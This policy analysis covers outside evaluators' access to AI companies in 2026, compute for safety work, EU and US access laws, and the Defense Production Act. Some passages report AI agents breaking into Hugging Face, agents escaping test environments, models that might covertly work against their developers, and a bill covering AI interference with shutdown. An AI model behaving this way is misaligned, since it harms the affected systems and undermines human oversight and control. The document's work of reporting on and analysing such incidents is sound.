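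The rule would also have to specify which total the percentage applies to. In the illustration by Dean and Larsen described earlier, a company uses 51% of its compute to serve customers. Reserving 20% of all its compute for safety would take 41% of the remainder, while reserving 20% of the remainder would take less than 10% of the total. OpenAI's experience suggests that the law should also fix the period, require current hardware or adjust for its age, and use a total that grows with the company. Dean and Larsen's proposal that companies log every workload would help an auditor check the arithmetic, but the auditor would still need to understand the experiments to judge whether the company had labelled them honestly.

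A tax credit would be gentler, because a company could ignore it. But the government would pay for some work that the company was going to do anyway. Suppose a company spends $800 million a year on safety compute, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $1 billion. The credit costs taxpayers $200 million and produces $200 million of extra spending. If the company instead relabels $200 million of ordinary product testing as safety compute, taxpayers pay the same amount and get no extra safety work. A credit is also a weak incentive for a company with no taxable profit, unless the government pays it out in cash.

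Both policies would work better if someone outside the company decided how to use the compute. A law could require each large developer to set aside 1% of its capacity for independent researchers, with expert reviewers choosing the projects as they did in the COVID-19 consortium. The reviewers would still have to decide which proposals were about safety, but they wouldn't benefit from defining safety too broadly. For OpenAI, 1% of its estimated fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times CSET's estimate for the whole early NAIRR pilot.

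## What do AI companies open to outside evaluators when no law requires it?

Even with thousands of accelerators, a safety researcher can't examine a model that its developer keeps private. For several years, AI companies mostly let outsiders test a model briefly before release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. No law required either company to do this, and their terms differed widely.

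### Early tests and the government institutes

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unfinished models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The testers included the group that later became METR. They couldn't retrain the model and never received the final version, and a non-disclosure agreement left them no right to publish their findings. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit.

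At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The UK had set up an AI Safety Institute to run such tests, but press reports in April 2024 said that most of the leading developers had not yet given it early access to their newest models. The agreement carried no penalty, so a developer that released an untested model risked only criticism.

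The US institute then signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for tests before and after release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* described the first joint test by the American and British institutes, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked, and the institutes could publish these faults even though the testing was voluntary.

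OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, that both institutes and several private evaluators had received early versions of its o3 model. But METR was unhappy about how little time it had to test o3 and a smaller model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. The dispute shows that a company can keep a promise of early access and still leave too little time for a thorough test.

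On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days. The order limits how long a test can last, but because this access is also voluntary, it does not ensure that any test takes place.

Meanwhile, companies had begun to give METR access to more than their models. For METR's review of a risk report in October 2025, Anthropic provided internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. In its pilot with several companies in early 2026, METR could use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

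METR was still willing to criticise a company that had given it access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated AI research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

### The Hugging Face breach and the promises that followed

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do damage inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to warnings,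 and a tester who sees only the model learns little about either.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigate the breach. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reported that they spent six days on site over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quoted them admitting that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

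The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. They also admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, even if their contract lets them write frankly.

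On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to admit independent evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this, and said evaluators would have "employee-like access".

The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text didn't explain how to carry it out. A company could sign and still decide for itself how many evaluators to admit, for how long and to which systems. The next day, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the new arrangements might "not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on the company's decisions.

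### Bargaining over what evaluators could publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two unnamed people cited by The Indian Express said that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position, at least towards some evaluators.

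Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. However, the news agency had seen an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

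The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. The two sides discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would make it harder for staff to speak candidly. The bar on working at two companies seems easier to justify, but few people have the skills for this work, so it would limit how many companies evaluators could examine.

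Evaluators had their own demands. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a report on a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for one on poor management.

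A company's right to approve reports does more harm than a right to redact them. Suppose outsiders write ten reports and five are unfavourable. If the company approves all the favourable reports and only two of the unfavourable ones, the public sees seven reports, of which 29% are unfavourable rather than half. If the company can only redact, the public sees all ten verdicts but may be unable to check the evidence for them.

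Evaluators may hold back even without a formal veto, because they need the company to invite them again. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and in August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. That makes it less financially dependent on those companies, but it can only get access to an unreleased model from the company that developed it.

### What Anthropic gave METR

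Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and its own staff understand about its systems.

Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of models pursuing unintended goals, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material.

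Only METR has these terms. CNA reported that Anthropic was setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

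The tiers let a company test a new evaluator's discretion before sharing its most sensitive information. They also mean that an evaluator has to please the company to move up, and that the newest evaluators are the least likely to tell the public bad news.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access, but it is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it. A bank examiner has legal authority to demand records, and the bank can't choose a different examiner.

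### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

OpenAI announced its own first phase on 16 November, with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic (from Infobae and CNA) with the terms for Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI (from Transluce, Mowshowitz and Mother Jones).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No announced end date | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
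| Team | Six people | Six people | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Premises and equipment | Office space and company computers | Works inside OpenAI | Temporary workspace and devices on site |
| Compute | Use of internal tools | OpenAI supplies tools and compute for tests | OpenAI pays for compute |
| Models and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exclusions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
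| Staff interviews | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
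| Disputes | METR may criticise redactions in public | OpenAI's common procedure for assessors | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee |

Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because Apollo's main argument for embedding was that the worst problems may arise before release. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with influence over the company will read them even though the public won't.

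Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will see saved versions of the model, records of its actions and reports from OpenAI's monitoring systems. It can set its own priorities, but only for that run and within the agreed access and resources. As of November, the two organisations had only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring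 systems.

Goodfire's role is harder to describe as independent assessment. Its researchers study models' internal calculations and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

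Assessors have far more time in the new projects than they had in the Hugging Face inquiry. Three researchers spent six days each on that inquiry, a total of 18 working days. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days.

Little is public about how either side could end an arrangement early. Transluce's pilot has a fixed end, and both sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. METR's access at Anthropic has no announced end, which should let METR follow a model through training, but Anthropic might still be free to end the access. Individual evaluators may also face restrictions when they leave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "cool off periods", presumably to stop someone from going straight to a competitor.

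None of these embedded teams seems to have published an assessment by the start of December. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months would last until mid-March if they began on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the programme's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed.

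OpenAI's rules may deter the employees who have the most to tell Apollo's team. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts the team, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would therefore be taking a risk by contacting the team.

OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knew better than most people what outsiders had needed, though he isn't a neutral witness.

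Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company had too much control over who investigated it and whom the investigators could interview. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted evaluators, ideally, to have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

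OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request formal statements about things they hear informally. ITPro also quoted OpenAI as saying that it offers material including source code, training data and monitoring systems "based on what each evaluation needs."

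Some limits are reasonable in a first attempt, since a team with four months to check four specific claims may learn more than one free to examine the whole company. But a narrow assignment makes it harder to find problems that nobody thought to include. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the researchers had to notice for themselves that some transcripts were missing.

The agreements OpenAI signed in November do not keep Altman's September promise. OpenAI could still keep it in a later phase, and the follow-up with Transluce would be a chance to do so. As Mowshowitz noticed, OpenAI's announcement of the agreements did not cite Altman's promise. It cited the White House Accord, which is much easier to satisfy.

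### What survives redaction

A report METR published on 5 November gives some idea of the effect redactions can have. METR had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The project was separate from the embedded arrangement and began before it. The blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort at fifteen interviews and about two and a half full-time staff, which would be roughly 140 working days in total.

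METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to trust its judgment more than they ideally should.

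Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what caused the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

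His argument is plausible, but outsiders can't assess it without seeing the information. The same reasoning would justify more secrecy as the findings became more alarming, because a company that found a way to dramatically accelerate its research would have even more to hide.

The public still learned something from METR's report that it couldn't have learned otherwise. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's right to redact kept most of the evidence from readers,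 but it didn't prevent METR from publishing the finding.

### How voluntary was it?

Anthropic has the better claim to have acted voluntarily, because it let METR examine internal documents and interview staff in 2025, long before the Hugging Face breach, and Amodei made his promise more than two weeks before the Accord. It may not have acted from goodwill alone, since a company preparing to sell shares may gain from an outside group's confirmation that it takes safety seriously.

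OpenAI had also worked with outside testers for years, but it promised employee-like access only after its own agents had caused a major incident and a competitor had made the same offer. California's lawsuit added pressure in November. The state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The lawsuit can't have started the talks, because OpenAI was already negotiating with evaluators in early October.

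In the earlier inequality, these events raised the cost of refusing, but they had much less effect on how much access a company would give once it had agreed. Let *a* be the depth of access, *c*(*a*) its cost to the company, and *B*(*a*) the value to the company of avoiding criticism, regulation and lost business by giving that access. A company that cares only about money chooses the depth that maximizes *B*(*a*) − *c*(*a*).

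Suppose a limited pilot costs a company $5 million and employee-like access costs it $20 million, mostly because of the risk to trade secrets. If the public can't tell the two apart, each might be worth $30 million to the company. The company then chooses the pilot, because it gains $25 million from the pilot and would gain only $10 million from employee-like access. If the public can tell the difference, employee-like access might be worth $50 million, and the company chooses it because the gain rises to $30 million.

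An evaluator's freedom to describe its working conditions is valuable even when the description reveals nothing about a model. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. METR made a similar promise, quoted by Reuters, that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits on its work. These disclosures let customers, investors and legislators tell whether a company admits evaluators to most of its systems or gives them only a desk and a few contacts.

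## Which AI laws require companies to give access?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and decided how much to show them. European Union (EU) law lets a regulator make both choices, though by early December there was no sign that the regulator had done so. Illinois will require audits from 2028, while other American states mostly require reports. Three bills pending in Congress would go further.

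### From a question to a fine in the European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these companies. A case can go from a question to a fine in five steps:

1. The Commission asks for documents or other information under Article 91 of the Act.
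2. If the answers aren't enough to show whether the company is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also do this to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of national representatives.
3. The Commission demands access to the model, giving its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
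4. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.
5. If the company has broken the rules or refused a request, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a reply and can then impose a fine.

A company can be fined for refusing access even if its model is safe. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

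A separate regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets the European Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and for more if the evaluation requires it, so this access could go at least as far as Altman's September promise. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work, which should stop the company from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them.

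The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The company may object that an expert isn't independent, but it has no veto. In judging independence, the Commission considers any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't exclude groups such as METR and Apollo outright, but this could count against them, because they gained their experience of this work through access that companies gave them.

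The experts must keep companies' secrets. The public might therefore learn less from a compulsory evaluation than it did from METR's report on Anthropic.

In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must first find initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

### Four months of enforcement

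The AI Office could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, although companies have another year for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The requests were headed "Simple request for information", and companies with the riskiest models had to answer extra questions. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests, which covered safety, security and how the companies train their models, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

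Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored them after release. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said they had done so, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing.

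The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had apparently not yet demanded access to either company's models.

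The Act may not cover these incidents, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* therefore thought it didn't apply, but a Commission official argued that it could if a model broke out of a test and affected the EU market. The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

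This dispute also matters for evaluators, because if the exemption applies, a company might be able to refuse them access to a model it uses only internally.

### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, so the company may worry more about bad publicity.

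Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that SB 315 was the only one of the three states' frontier laws to require third-party audits. California added audit legislation later in the year. Virginia has only told its officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers is feasible.

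An audit usually requires more access than a report does, because the auditor has to see the evidence behind the company's statements. But an auditor checking whether a company followed its own safety plan might need only documents and interviews, not access to the model. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with financial auditors, the auditors will have a reason to avoid upsetting them.

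### Does any law require compute or premises?

None of these laws appears to require companies to give chips to outside researchers, reserve compute for safety work or host inspectors in their data centres. California's transparency law set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which would add public capacity without requiring companies to supply any.

EU law comes closest to requiring companies to provide compute. When the Commission demands access to a model, it can specify how quickly the model must respond and how much work it must handle. The company then has to run the model on enough hardware to meet those requirements. An evaluation that needed 200 accelerators for 30 days would cost $360,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's article on access provides for paying the company, so the company would presumably bear this cost.

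This duty covers only evaluations of the company's own model. The Commission couldn't use it to obtain chips for testing a competitor's model or for an emergency. Older laws, such as the US Defense Production Act, may give governments wider powers.

The duty also falls on the model's provider, which may not own the hardware. OpenAI could give an evaluator an account on the servers it rents, but probably couldn't let the evaluator into the building that houses them without other firms' permission. The regulation mentions access to infrastructure but doesn't specify whether this includes physical entry.

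### Three bills in Congress

Each of the three main federal bills has sponsors from both parties. They differ mainly in who would examine the companies and when.

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
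| Introduced | 10 November 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models that the Commerce Department would define | Frontier developers | Operators earning at least $500 million a year from a system that used over $100 million of compute |
| Who would examine them | National Security Agency (NSA) | Independent auditors | Department of Homeland Security |
| When | Before release and after substantial changes | Through audits and continuing safety assessments | After a shutdown order |
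| Main means of enforcement | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |

The American AI Security Act would require the pre-release access that President Trump's June order left voluntary. Developers would have to give the NSA their models and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway, MeriTalk reported.

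The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to cut off users and shut a system down. Companies would have 15 days to report incidents such as an AI system interfering with a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail.

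After the company confirmed that it had obeyed an order, officials would have to verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic method. This is the clearest provision for entering premises in any of these measures, but inspection is optional and would happen only after an order. The bill offers companies no compensation for a shutdown.

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began during a test that used an unreleased model.

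Even without such a law, the federal government has already forced a company to withdraw models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls can restrict who uses a model, but they don't require companies to give evaluators access.

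### The bills after the midterm elections

Congress had passed none of the three bills by the start of December. Lieu hoped to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends has to start again in the new one.

The November elections improved the prospects for AI legislation. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House Democrats also elected Lieu to their leadership. But Democrats would still need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster, a tactic for delaying a vote. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding the veto could take up to 31 Republican votes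 in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The FRONTIER Act also faces a dispute over which state laws it should override. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers over audits, incident reports and disclosure of risks. In November Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal rules, which would leave states free to adopt stricter audit rules. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes.

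### The case for making access compulsory

Gottheimer argues that voluntary tests can't replace a national security review. He says outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job.

A mandate would also spread the burden more evenly. Anthropic now spends staff time on METR and risks its trade secrets, while a competitor that gives outsiders no access does neither. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such a law would cost a company that already does these things less than it would cost its competitors, so Amodei's support is partly self-interested, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

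A law that requires access can prevent a company from choosing its assessor. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, but under the EU rules OpenAI could only object to the Commission's experts. An audit law that let companies hire their own auditors would lose much of this advantage.

Compulsory access can also continue after a critical report. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach admitted they worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders again. An evaluator working for the Commission has less reason to worry, because a company that denies it access risks a fine of 3% of its turnover.

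Supporters of the Kill Switch Act make a narrower argument. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the bill a "commonsense safeguard". A voluntary promise would be least reliable during an emergency, when shutting down a popular model would cost the company the most.

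### The case against

The White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and help China catch up. A review before release delays a product, but the American AI Security Act would limit the delay to 60 days if the company accepted the NSA's recommendations.

A government may also lack the staff to use the access it demands. If six companies each released four models or major updates a year, and each review took 60 days, the NSA would need four teams working all year to finish the 24 reviews. With two teams, about half the models could reach the public without a completed review, because the bill lets companies go ahead when the government misses its deadline.

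The Kill Switch Act would assign most of its work to CISA, the agency that used to inspect chemical plants. Gottheimer has urged Congress to make sure CISA has enough staff and money, and Senate appropriators have proposed more than $60 million to fill critical positions there. The EU has a similar problem. Virkkunen has acknowledged that the Commission lacks an overall view of the incidents.

Sharing a model's weights makes them easier to steal. If four organisations hold copies and each has an independent 1% chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Evaluators could avoid extra copies by working on the company's own systems, which the EU regulation allows. But if the Commission makes a company switch off its logs, the company may find it harder to notice a thief using an evaluator's account.

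Companies may also do only what the law requires. The American Gas Association raised this objection to pipeline rules, saying that mandates provide a ceiling. In the previous section's example, a company chose employee-like access, which cost $20 million and was worth $50 million to it, over a limited pilot, which cost $5 million and was worth $30 million. If both arrangements complied with an audit law and customers stopped distinguishing between them, each might be worth $30 million. The company would then save $15 million by switching to the pilot.

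The EU's approach reduces this danger because the Commission decides how much access each evaluation needs, and it can ask for more access than employees have. The Commission can't rely on a checklist, though, so it needs staff who understand the models well enough to know what to ask for.

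## When can a government take private capacity, and what must it pay?

If the US government wanted temporary use of a company's chips, it would probably turn to the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. The Constitution governs whether the government must pay the owner and when government inspectors need a warrant.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

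Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the Act's main powers to compel companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the president can make a company put defence orders ahead of its other work. The government uses this power regularly, including for software and IT services. The president can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires.

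The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, found that the government had barely used it since, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let the government use it.

A person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a cloud company, but the prison term might worry its executives. Section 707 protects companies that obey from liability for damages that result. If a cloud company delayed a customer's training run to fill a government order, it would have a defence if the customer sued.

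Title I is better suited to obtaining capacity than access to models. Cloud companies rent out accelerators, so an order for 1,000 at the normal price would be for something they already sell. The government would have to connect the order to national defence, but the Act defines this broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. An order to let evaluators examine an unreleased model would be harder to defend, because the developer doesn't sell such access. The regulations let companies reject priority orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

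Title VII lets the government demand information, and President Biden relied on it in 2023 for the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110. Developers had to report large training runs, safety-test results and how they protected model weights. The rules also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s at the precision commonly used for training. The order was revoked, but the power remains in the statute for a later president to use.

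Title II of the original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. A president can't simply seize property without such a law. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills to prevent a strike. A 1948 law still allows the president to take over plants that refuse certain military orders, but it deals with articles and materials for the armed forces, so it is a poor fit for computing time.

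### An Act that keeps nearly expiring

The Defense Production Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but only until 11 December. The Act has always had an expiry date, which Congress must extend to keep it in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that in December 2025 Congress moved this date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September extended the Act again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set the new date of 11 December, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the signed law extended defence production powers.

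The administration was still using the Act in October, when it announced that it would spend $150 million under it to raise petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Another extension seemed likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that senators expected a further stopgap lasting until February or March, although Congress hadn't passed one. A longer renewal would make the Act more dependable, and *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed keeping it in force until September 2031.

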